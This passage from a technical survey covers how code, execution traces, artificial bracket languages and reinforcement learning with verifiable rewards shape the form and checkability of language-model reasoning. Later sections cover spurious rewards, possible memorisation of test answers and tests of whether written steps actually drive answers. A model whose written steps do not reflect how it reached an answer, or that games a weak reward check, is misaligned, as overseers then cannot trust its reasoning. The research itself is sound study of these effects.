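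The benefit may also be small, because formal proofs can leave out intermediate steps. The Lean proof that 3 × 12 − 5 = 31 consisted only of the command `by decide`, and longer proofs also rely on such commands. The kernel can check everything these commands produce, but that output is not in the proof text used for training. A model may therefore learn which command works without learning to write out the intermediate steps.

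### Steps paired with programs

Lu and colleagues tried to keep both the argument and the check by attaching a short program to each step of ordinary mathematics. They began with 16.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, textbooks, synthetic text and code. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, looked for computations in this text and wrote down the conditions, the expression, the result and a Python program for each. For the pens, an entry might look like this:

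> Conditions: 3 boxes, 12 pens in each, 5 broken. Expression: 3 × 12 − 5. Result: 31. Program: `print(3 * 12 - 5)`

Lu and colleagues ran each program through an interpreter and kept the entry only if the output matched the stated result. This removed about an eighth of the material and left 2.7 billion tokens, 14 percent of the final corpus.

The filter catches arithmetic errors but not errors in setting up the problem, because the same model wrote the program and the stated result and can make the same mistake in both.

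Adding this material to the other mathematical data raised the MATH score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 34.7 to 38.4 percent and its GSM8K score from 65.8 to 69.9. Lu and colleagues then used the smaller coding model to test the parts separately:

| Added to the basic mathematical data | MATH | GSM8K | SAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 16.7% | 22.7% | 40.6% |
| Programs only | 14.6% | 22.1% | 43.8% |
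| Text rewritten by the same language model | 15.7% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
| Steps with programs | 17.8% | 25.5% | 59.4% |

On MATH, programs without their steps did worse than plain rewriting, even though an interpreter had checked every program. Checked code therefore seems to help most when it is paired with an explanation, which fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that mixed code and text accounts for much of the benefit credited to code. The paired material also contains more text than either half, which may explain part of its advantage. If each run made the same number of passes through its data, the model with paired material trained for longer.

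All these scores are for final answers. Lu and colleagues came closer to testing checkable output when they fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3 to write solutions that mix prose with Python for an interpreter to run. After this fine-tuning, the original model scored 56.1 percent on MATH, the version trained on the basic mathematical data scored 62.9, and the version that had also trained on steps with programs scored 65.1. The earlier mathematical training improved accuracy, but because fine-tuning taught all three models the format, the experiment did not test whether they would have chosen it unprompted.

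### Recorded program states

The text of a program does not show the values of its variables as it runs, but an execution trace does. Consider a program that reuses one variable:

```python
pens = 12
pens = pens * 3
pens = pens - 5
```

| Line | State afterwards | Check |
|---|---|---|
| `pens = 12` | `pens` is 12 | Read the value from the program |
| `pens = pens * 3` | `pens` is 36 | Multiply the previous value, 12, by 3 |
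| `pens = pens - 5` | `pens` is 31 | Subtract 5 from the previous value, 36 |

The previous state and the current line determine the next state, so each row of the trace has only one correct value. If the program contains a loop or a condition, the trace also has to show which line runs next, and an interpreter can check that too. Programs that use random numbers or the time of day are harder to check, because a second run may differ from the first.

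A checker can compare a model's trace with the program's actual run or with the model's own earlier states. Suppose the model writes 35 on the second line and 30 on the third. Rerunning the whole program shows that both values are wrong. If the checker starts from the model's 35 and runs only the third line, it gets 30 and accepts that step. The second method shows that the model made one mistake, in the multiplication on the second line, and then continued correctly.

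Interpreters can produce execution traces in almost unlimited quantity. Meta mid-trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (2025) partly on traces of Python programs, which show the executed lines with the values of local variables. A model trained this way can predict a program's run state by state, and an interpreter can then check every state. This improves checkability more directly than a higher benchmark score does, but the check doesn't show whether the program fits the problem or whether the model uses the states it writes to reach its answer.

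*Reasoning Core* (2026) applies the same idea to a wider range of symbolic tasks. It is a software library that generates problems algorithmically, verifies answers with external solvers, and can attach a reasoning trace to each problem for use in pretraining. The same solvers can supply rewards in later reinforcement learning, but they score only the answer, so a response with an invalid trace could still earn a reward.

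### Artificial languages before ordinary text

Strings that obey exact rules may be useful even if they aren't about anything. In *pre-pretraining*, developers briefly train a new network on such strings before training it on ordinary text. The strings contain no facts and no English, so any benefit has to come from their structure.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages made of brackets. With one type of bracket, a single counter is enough to check whether a string is valid. Let d(i) be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets in the first i symbols of a string of length n. The string is valid if d(i) never falls below 0 and d(n) = 0. The best-performing language in the study, Shuffle Dyck, has many types of bracket and applies this rule to each type separately, so it allows `( [ ) ]`, where the pairs cross.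 Ordinary nested brackets do not allow this, because the square bracket opened last and has to close first. Checking nested brackets of several types therefore takes more than one counter per type.

Hu and colleagues argue that a useful language should have dependencies like those in natural language but be simple enough for a transformer, the standard design for language models, to learn reliably. Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions. In models with 160 million parameters, it lowered the loss on ordinary text more than nested brackets did, while a language of copied strings such as `123123` didn't help and random strings did harm. The rule behind Shuffle Dyck itself matters, because strings that imitated only its frequencies of single brackets, pairs and triples also did worse.

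Training on Shuffle Dyck, an artificial language of brackets, worked best at 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens. Longer training made the model worse at ordinary text.

Later studies tried other rules. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (*Procedural Pretraining*, 2026) used short exercises such as sorting a list, removing its duplicates or merging two lists. Lee, Han and colleagues (*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, 2026) generated grids of 12 by 12 cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Every sequence follows a different rule, so the model has to work it out from the earlier grids. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (*Logic Before Language*, 2026) used logical derivations. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, 2026) ran the largest test of brackets, training models with up to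 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens.

| Study | Artificial data | Amount | Parameters | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Brackets | 30 million tokens | 1 billion | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | List exercises | 2 to 10 million tokens | About 0.1 billion | Same loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics |
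| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 164 million tokens | 3 billion | Same loss up to 1.6 times as fast |
| Cheng and colleagues | Logical derivations | 2.5 billion tokens | 0.25 billion | 80% accuracy on simple language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Brackets | About 1% of training | 3 billion | Same benchmark average with at least 21 billion fewer tokens |

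Every saving in the table is a reduction in the ordinary text a model needs to reach a given loss or score. Some of these models also end up more accurate than models trained without the artificial data, but the gains are mostly small. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' longest runs, training on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.6 points with one text corpus and 1.2 with another. The benchmarks cover reading, science questions and common sense, and none requires a written derivation.

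Lee and colleagues tested mathematics by fine-tuning a 1.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and letting it try each problem 32 times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer was 37.9 percent with training on cellular automata and 36.6 percent without it. The difference is statistically significant but small. A problem also counts as solved even if 31 of the 32 attempts fail, so the result doesn't show that the model reliably writes valid steps.

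The gain for programming is sometimes clearer. Jiang and colleagues tested models with 124 million parameters on short Python problems. The model trained without the list exercises solved none in up to 80 attempts each, while the one that started with the exercises solved a few. An interpreter ran the programs, so the gain is in output that passes a check. However, this was the smallest model size in the group, and the scores remained very low.

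### Training on derivations

The logical derivations of Cheng and colleagues resemble checkable reasoning most closely. Their generator has a library of 247 inference patterns. It picks a conclusion, such as "Q or P", and finds a pattern that would produce it. One such pattern needs the premises "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". The generator can then look for patterns that would produce each premise, and so on, building a tree of valid steps. During training, the model receives the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, and predicts the next step.

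After 100 billion tokens of educational web text, the model that started with derivations averaged 87.4 percent on 17 simple tasks, which include changing the form of words, manipulating strings and combining such operations. The model that started with brackets averaged 80.3 percent, and the model trained only on text averaged 77.3 percent. Starting with either derivations or brackets lowered perplexity on ordinary text, the exponential of the average loss, by only about 1 percent compared with training only on text.

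The choice of tasks favours the artificial data. Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of the models that started with artificial data reached 80 percent on it, so they would have dropped any task on which only the ordinary model succeeded. The main results also come from a single run of each kind.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test reasoning in natural language. Before training on text, they replace the layers that convert logical symbols to and from the network's internal form with new layers for English words, so the model can no longer write the formulas it trained on. It can keep internal processes learned from the derivations, such as linking a conclusion to earlier premises. But if it later lays out its steps more explicitly, it will have learned that layout from ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also replace these layers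 in their main experiments on text.

### How reliable the gains are, and where they come from

The reported saving of 33 percent comes from one run of the larger model. To test such gains more widely, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models in six European languages with four kinds of bracket data and two tokenizers, running every combination three times. For English, seven of the eight combinations with the smallest models improved in all three runs. Of the 40 combinations for the other five languages, 13 improved in all three runs, six got worse in all three, and 21 improved in some runs and got worse in others, depending on the random starting point.

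By chance alone, about 5 of 40 combinations would improve in all three runs, so brackets probably help in some of these languages. But a single run can easily show the effect in the wrong direction. Riazhskykh and colleagues used small models and only 655 million tokens of text, far less than Yamaguchi and colleagues used, and the effect may be steadier in longer training. Yamaguchi and colleagues also relied mostly on single runs, although they repeated one of their main comparisons three times.

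The explanation is also in dispute. Hu and colleagues found that training on artificial languages made models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and suggested that models learn a structure from brackets that they can reuse for grammar. In support, the attention heads (the parts of the network that look up earlier tokens) that were most important for brackets remained important for grammar after training on English.

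Yamaguchi and colleagues found little support for the grammar explanation at larger scale. Grammar improved by more than its variation between checkpoints in only one of 12 combinations of model size and text corpus. In all 12, however, brackets improved the prediction of a list of nouns that had appeared earlier in the same text. They conclude that brackets teach a model to find a particular earlier item, which it must do to match a closing bracket to its opening one. This could help with long derivations, where a step may depend on a result from many lines before, but they did not test any.

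In another of their results, training 3-billion-parameter models to remove duplicates from a list lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points, which they attribute to the exercise not requiring the model to find a particular earlier position. Results from Jiang and colleagues cast some doubt on this explanation. They found the same exercise among the most helpful for text and code. In their very small models, transferring only the attention layers trained on it raised accuracy on a retrieval test from 11 to 89 percent, so the exercise evidently can teach retrieval.

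A simpler explanation may be the difference in quantity. Jiang and colleagues needed only a few million tokens of the exercise. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on it for 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens if the batches were as large as in the later training. Too many brackets also harm a model, so a few hundred times more of a narrow exercise might do the same. Testing both quantities in one set of models would settle whether quantity is the cause.

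### Combining artificial data with code and mathematics

Code and mathematics already contain brackets and long dependencies, so they might make the artificial strings redundant. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by raising the share of mathematics in one corpus from 1.3 to 17 percent, replacing web text. The gain from brackets barely changed, going from 1.9 to 2.0 points. When they removed all web text, leaving 82 percent code and 18 percent mathematics, the gain fell to 0.2 points.

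They infer that brackets help only when the corpus contains web text. But the benchmarks are in ordinary English, which a model trained only on code and mathematics has hardly seen. The brackets may still have helped that model with code or mathematics, but nobody measured this.

In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) mixed artificial tasks into the pretraining data instead of training on them first. Ordinary Python made up 70 percent of every mixture. The other 30 percent combined programming instructions and their solutions with 12 artificial tasks, which included executing small programs, searching, and updating stored values. Each model then received the same fine-tuning and made 20 attempts at each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

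| Artificial tasks, share of all data | Programming instructions, share of all data | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 22.5% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| 15% | 15% | 20.7% |
| 7.5% | 22.5% | 22.6% |
| 0% | 30% | 19.5% |

A model trained only on ordinary Python solved 16.5 percent. The artificial tasks therefore helped as a small part of the mixture but not when they filled the whole 30 percent. The model trained on the best mixture solved 37 problems and the one trained on the mixture without artificial tasks solved 32, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The programming instructions also had an advantage because the fine-tuning data came from the same collection.

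Rubin also let an automatic scheduler choose the mixture by favouring whichever data was expected to reduce loss fastest. The scheduler cut the programming instructions to less than 5 percent of the adjustable data within the first 5,000 steps. The resulting models' solve rates were 2.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower than those of models trained on comparable fixed mixtures. Text that follows exact rules can be easy for a model to learn to predict, so a rapid drop in loss on such text is poor evidence that the model is getting better at writing programs that pass a test.

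## How the mixture sets the form in which a model writes its reasoning

Most of the experiments described so far fixed the output format with a prompt or fine-tuning, so they show little about what a model would write by default. A pretrained model can usually continue a problem in several ways. After the question about the pens, it gives some probability to the bare answer "31", some to a sentence such as "Three boxes of 12 pens hold 36 pens", and some to the first line of a Python program. The opening tokens strongly affect the format of the rest, because a document that begins with a function definition rarely turns into prose.

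If a model uses several forms, its chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = Σ P(form) × P(correct | form),

where the sum runs over the forms. The mixture affects both factors. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, for example, mixing code into mathematical text made programs more reliable than written solutions. Fewer studies look at how often a model uses each form, although this determines how much a checker has to work with.

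Next-token training pushes a model to use each form of reasoning about as often as that form appears in the training data. If a fifth of the solutions to a certain type of problem in the corpus are programs, a well-trained model that samples from its own probabilities will write a program for about a fifth of such problems. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the same model may never write one.

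The prompt can override these habits. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made several models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" and tested them on 500 problems from MATH. No interpreter was available, so the models had to predict what their programs would print.

| Model | Accuracy with the usual prompt | Accuracy when forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|
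| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

One sentence in the prompt was enough to change the form of the reasoning, but it helped only one of these four models. A prompt can therefore get a model to write programs even when the model is bad at solving problems with them.

### Steps that connect separate documents

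Prystawski, Li and Goodman propose in *Why think step by step?* (2023) that intermediate steps help, even though they add no new information about the world, because of how documents group facts. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages link France directly to the climate of its capital. A model that writes down "Paris" first can use what it learned from both pages.

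In terms of probability, suppose A influences B, B influences C, and A tells us nothing more about C once we know B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the values of B. Say A is true half the time. B is true with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if it is false, and C is true with probability 0.8 if B is true and 0.1 if it is false. When A is true, C is true with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that has never seen A and C together may ignore A and fall back on the overall frequency of C, which is 0.45. By generating B first, it can get close to 0.73.

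Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for chains of variables in which the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. They also tested it on artificial worlds of 100 true-or-false variables linked by random influences. Each training sample listed the values of a few variables in random order, as in "X42=1", and 25 pairs of related variables never appeared in the same sample. They trained a small transformer on about 920 million tokens, then had it estimate the probability of one variable's value in such a pair given the other's, either directly or after generating values for other variables it selected.

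Generating other variables first made the estimates much more accurate when each sample covered variables that influenced each other. It made little difference when samples covered nearly all the variables. When samples covered variables that had little influence on each other, the model had no reliable local relationships to combine and mostly returned overall frequencies. Generating irrelevant variables first didn't help, so the benefit came from the content of the steps, not the extra tokens.

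The model in this experiment learned to produce useful steps from data that contained no worked solutions, only facts grouped in the right way. But the steps couldn't be checked individually, as an equation can. Each one was a random draw from a probability distribution, so a checker could test whether "X42=1" came up at the right rate over many samples, but it couldn't reject a single occurrence. A mixture can therefore make steps more useful to a model without making them easier to check.

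### The documents behind an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated how documents in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Retraining the models without each document in turn would have taken far too much compute, so they used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a particular answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training.

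For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For three kinds of simple mathematical problem, the answer and the intermediate results rarely appeared in the influential documents. A document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same kind, even though the numbers were different. Many of these documents demonstrated a procedure with a formula or a program. Code was overrepresented both among the documents that most raised the probability of an answer and among those that most lowered it.

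This suggests that the models learned methods from their training data and applied them to new numbers. The finding also fits the mixed results of removing code from pretraining, since some code helped and some did harm. But an influence score only approximates what retraining would show. It covers the whole text of an answer, so a document can score highly for teaching the method, the layout or both. This study and that of Prystawski and colleagues predate most of the training that now shapes a finished model's reasoning, so they describe the habits that reinforcement learning starts from.

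### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

The simplest version of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains the model on its own correct attempts and discards the rest. A form of reasoning that succeeds more often than average makes up a larger share of the correct attempts than of all attempts, so the model uses it more in the next round.

Suppose a model writes a program in 20 percent of its attempts and prose in the rest, and that programs succeed 60 percent of the time and prose 40 percent. In 100 attempts, 12 programs and 32 prose answers succeed, so programs make up 12 of the 44 correct attempts, or about 27 percent. At these success rates, each round of keeping only the correct attempts multiplies the odds of a program by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

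| Rounds | Share of programs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 58.7% |

Overall accuracy rises by almost 15 points, although the model gets no better at writing either programs or prose. By the same arithmetic, programs can also lose share. If their share starts at 80 percent but they succeed with probability 0.3, compared with 0.4 for prose, it falls below half after five rounds and to 18 percent after ten.

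This simplified account assumes that each form has a fixed success rate, that the model reproduces the new shares exactly, and that nothing penalises wrong answers. In practice, a form can improve with training, and one form may suit only some problems. The basic pattern still appears in real models. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant trained on verifiable mathematical rewards, and reports that the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates were consistently more common in the variant.

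### How many long demonstrations are enough

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied an extreme case in which one form always gives the right answer and the other is right half the time. The task is to multiply d numbers, each either 1 or −1. A long demonstration writes out the running product after each number, and a short one gives only the final product. For the numbers 1, −1, −1, the long demonstration is "1, −1, 1" and the short one is "1".

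A simple program could check every step of the long version. Each step is also easy to learn, because it requires only the previous product and the next number. Learning the short version is believed to require an enormous number of examples once d is large, because any one of the numbers can reverse the answer.

Let p be the share of long demonstrations. The model learns the long form and matches its frequency, so when sampling it writes a long, correct answer with probability p and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. Greedy decoding behaves very differently, and the switch comes at p = 1/3:

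1. The first token of a long answer is always the first number, x₁. The first token of a short answer is the final product, which equals x₁ half the time. So x₁ has probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, which is more than a half, and the model writes it.
2. The model then has to continue or stop. Given that it has written x₁, the probability that this is the start of a long answer is p divided by (1 + p)/2, or 2p/(1 + p).
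3. The model continues only if 2p/(1 + p) is greater than 1/2, which means p > 1/3.

Below this threshold, the model writes x₁, stops, and is right half the time, while above it the model writes out every step and is always right. The transformers that Tsilivis and colleagues trained switched from the short answer to the full one at about the same threshold. With 50 numbers and p = 0.25, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near chance after almost 13 million training sequences, even though the model could already produce perfect long answers when sampling.

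Reinforcement learning can move such a model across the threshold. Long answers succeed with probability 1 and short ones with probability 1/2, so each round of training on correct attempts doubles the odds of a long answer. One round raises p from 0.25 to 0.4. Crossing the threshold takes four rounds from p = 0.05 and nine from p = 0.001. In most of the experiments, a reward for the final answer was enough, and responses grew from 1 token to 50. The explicit form became dominant without any reward for length or valid steps, because it was the only form that did better than guessing.

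The one-third threshold is specific to this task. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to multiply whole numbers, with the working shown in only some examples, the threshold was close to one half. This is probably because short answers in that task begin with a special marker, so the two forms differ from the first token and the model produces the more common one. Such a threshold depends on where the forms diverge, so a developer cannot use it to set a target share of worked solutions for pretraining.

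The long form also has to work before reinforcement learning starts. When 10 percent of the seven-digit multiplication examples showed working, the model did not learn the long form in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had nothing useful to amplify. In the task with 1s and −1s, starting reinforcement learning too early could make answers longer without making them correct.

Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on GSM8K solutions, 95 percent of which had their steps removed. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned on full solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap as the responses grew longer. With more training, accuracy rose above that model's, and the responses stopped resembling the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues think the model was then drawing on its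 pretraining data, which they could not control.

### Programs against prose in a known mixture

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, controlled the whole history. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on open mathematical text and code, and added up to three sets of problems with solutions, each in a recognisable form:

- *Plain functions*, from the TinyGSM dataset. Every solution is a Python function with the same name, and the question appears as a comment at the top.
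- *Tagged code*, from OpenMathInstruct-1, in which a short program sits between two markers.
- *Prose*, from OpenMathInstruct-2, with the steps in ordinary mathematical language and the final answer in a box.

In the form of a plain function, the problem about the pens would look like this:

```python
def simple_math_problem() -> int:
    """Three boxes hold 12 pens each, and 5 are broken. How many work?"""
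    total_pens = 3 * 12
    result = total_pens - 5
    return result
```

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K problems with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded only correct final answers. An interpreter ran any program a model wrote.

| Parameters | Solutions in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | Form that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
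| 150 million | All three sets | Several forms | Plain functions |
| 150 million | Plain functions, tagged code repeated 4 times | 28% plain functions, 62% tagged code | Plain functions |
| 150 million | Plain functions, tagged code repeated 8 times | Similar shares, plain functions more accurate | Tagged code |
| 1 billion | All three sets | Prose least common, plain functions most accurate | Prose |
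| 1 billion | Plain functions, tagged code repeated 4 times | Both forms of code | Tagged code |

In each of these runs, one form replaced nearly all the others. In the small model trained on all three sets, this happened within the first pass through the problems and coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. In the run that started with 28 percent plain functions, the less common form became dominant, which fits the reweighting example well.

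Two of the other runs do not fit this account. When the pretraining data repeated the tagged code eight times, tagged code became the dominant form, although plain functions were more accurate at the start, and accuracy later fell. Training with GRPO instead of PPO gave the same result, so the cause is probably not specific to PPO. In the other run, the larger model moved to prose, although prose was its rarest form and plain functions were its most accurate. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. If so, accuracy may have risen faster for prose than for programs during training, which the assumption of fixed success rates rules out.

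The larger model ended up more accurate than the small one, but its reasoning was harder to check because it was written in prose, which an interpreter cannot run. The reward did not take ease of checking into account.

The training method also affects how far one form takes over. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the small model kept some prose and lost little accuracy. Expert iteration, in which the model repeatedly generates answers and trains on the correct ones, is the method closest to the reweighting example, but it shifted the balance of forms only slightly. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues think this is because they restarted from the original pretrained model in every round.

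Converging on one form has drawbacks. In the small model trained on all three sets, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end, even though single attempts had become more accurate. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern. Convergence also means that a model's programs can no longer be compared with its prose solutions, which is a rough way to check answers because two solutions in different forms are less likely to share a mistake.

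### Programs that nobody runs

When a model's pretraining mixture is secret, researchers can only infer it from the model's behavior. Shao, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba trained for mathematics, wrote Python in 65 percent of its answers to the MATH problems without being told to. It then wrote its own prediction of what the program would print. When asked for the distance between two points, it predicted the output correctly to more than a dozen digits.

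Shao, Li and colleagues found that the model's answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time when they included code. For answers without code, they report 28.0 percent in one place and 35.0 percent in another, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4 percent. The model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as a different story. They conjecture that its pretraining data contained many solutions that used code. The effect of rewording is consistent with this, since a model that imitates such documents would write code mainly for problems phrased like the ones in them.

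Shao, Li and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used five kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. The table shows the model after 150 training steps:

| What earned a reward | Answers with code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 49.4% |
| The correct answer | 47% | 78.2% |
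| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 72% | 76.4% |
| A particular wrong answer | 86% | 73.6% |
| Any answer in a box | 93% | 71.4% |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 82% | 65.0% |

Accuracy rose by at least 15 points under every reward. The use of code also rose under every reward except the one for correct answers, where it rose and then fell. By step 150 of that run, about 82 percent of answers in prose were correct, compared with about 74 percent of answers with code. The two groups contain different problems, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the prose answers had evidently become much more accurate, and the model was using prose more often.

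### Random rewards and remembered answers

Random rewards carry no information about which form is better, so in the reweighting example they should cause no systematic change. Shao, Li and colleagues trace the consistent rise in code and accuracy to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with probability 0.1 cannot rise above 0.12, but a token with probability 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore holds back rises in unlikely tokens more than in likely ones, and repeated random updates can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When the team removed clipping, the consistent rise disappeared, and code use and accuracy went up or down by chance in separate runs.

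The pretraining mixture matters even more when rewards are random than when they are informative. Random rewards would improve a model whose most common form of reasoning is also its best, but not one whose most common form is poor. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) accepts only part of this account. It argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, meaning how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It also notes that the starting accuracy of Qwen's mathematical models depends heavily on the format of the prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore be recovery from a poor prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a page by the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved the model's MATH result by 19.4 percent over the default.

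Another explanation is that the model's training data contained the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the unreliable results on Qwen to this contamination, and notes that methods with weak or random rewards fail to carry over to Llama or OLMo. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigated the mechanism inside the network. During training on spurious rewards, the model's predictions of the answer tokens became more confident while its predictions of the prompt got worse. The study also identifies a set of layers that, on its account, let the model retrieve a memorised solution without reasoning.

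The results of Shao, Li and colleagues on newer problems give this some support. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised accuracy by 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, written after the model's training data ended, every reward except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that researchers had observed contamination only in test sets such as the MATH problems. It adds that the data it considers is not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but that list may be incomplete.

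Memorisation may also be connected to the form of a model's reasoning. If the model saw a problem with a Python solution during training, starting to write Python could help it recall the answer. The code would then raise accuracy without computing anything. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al.) itself describes large gains from random rewards as not reflecting a real improvement in capability.

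### When the form that can be checked wins

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B mostly wrote code, although its prose answers were more accurate. Before reinforcement learning, it used code in 92 percent of its answers, with an accuracy of 39.9 percent, against 61.5 percent for the few answers in prose. Rewards for correct answers moved it towards prose. Across the rewards that changed how often it wrote code, problems on which it switched from code to prose accounted for 94 percent of the gain in accuracy. The 61.5 percent figure comes from only about 39 answers, perhaps to easier problems, but the size of the later gain suggests that prose was the better form for this model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated part of this experiment and found that format and random rewards, unlike rewards for correct answers, did little to reduce the model's use of code.

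The Llama 3.1 model in both studies wrote almost no code before or after reinforcement learning. Reweighting cannot amplify a form that a model never produces, so the pretraining mixture limits which forms reinforcement learning can strengthen. Later training can add a form, as it did in OLMo 2. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model wrote no code on these problems, but its fine-tuned version wrote code in 98 percent of answers, with an accuracy of only 21 percent. The fine-tuned version's accuracy fell when Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded it for putting an answer in a box, but rose by 8.9 points when they gave that reward only to answers without Python.

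A developer can also reward the form directly. In another experiment, Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded every answer that contained the word "python", correct or not. Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99 percent of its answers, which shows how quickly a model can abandon other forms when only one is rewarded. Accuracy rose clearly in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which were already good at reasoning in code, and improved little in the others. Searching for a word is a very weak test of checkability, since a program can contain the word and still fail to run.

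The usual reward depends only on the final answer. It favoured written-out steps over guessing in the task with 1s and −1s, and runnable functions in most of the small *Echo Chamber* models. The same kind of reward led the larger *Echo Chamber* model and Qwen2.5-7B to switch from code to prose. In some cases, such as when rewards are random, the algorithm strengthens existing habits. Otherwise, reinforcement learning will generally favour a checkable form only if that form gets more reward.

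## Whether the written steps drive the answer in models trained on checkable traces

A model may write explicit steps because they raise its score, but not use their content to reach its answer. Researchers can study this most easily in small models they train from scratch, because they know all the training data and the correct procedure for every problem.

### Altering a written step

Suppose a model answers the problem about the pens by first writing "3 × 12 = 36". A researcher changes 36 to 35 and lets the model continue. The model will answer 30 if it works from the written number, but still 31 if it works directly from the question. An answer of 12 would show only that the change had disturbed the model. *Causal dependence* is the extent to which the answer follows from the written steps, and researchers can measure it by how often the answer changes as the altered step implies.

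Comparing steps and answers without altering anything gives weaker evidence:

| Steps | Answer | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Correct | "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31. Answer: 31" | Nothing either way, since the model could have found 31 without the steps |
| Invalid | Correct | "3 × 12 = 35. 35 − 5 = 30. Answer: 31" | The answer did not follow from the steps |
| Valid | Wrong | "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31. Answer: 30" | The answer did not follow from the steps |
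| Invalid | Wrong | "3 × 12 = 35. 35 − 5 = 30. Answer: 30" | An error may have carried through, which would be a sign of dependence |

### Search traces in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted such combinations for models that find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data included traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell it reaches a score, which is the sum of g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps remaining that ignores walls. It keeps a list of open cells, repeatedly picks the one with the lowest score, and adds that cell's neighbours to the list, until it picks the goal. The line `create 4 7 c3 c5` records that A* added the cell at (4, 7) to the list, with g = 3 and h = 5. A `close` line records that it picked a cell.

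A checker replays each trace a model writes. It rejects any trace that enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the list, never reaches the goal, or leads to a different route from the model's answer.

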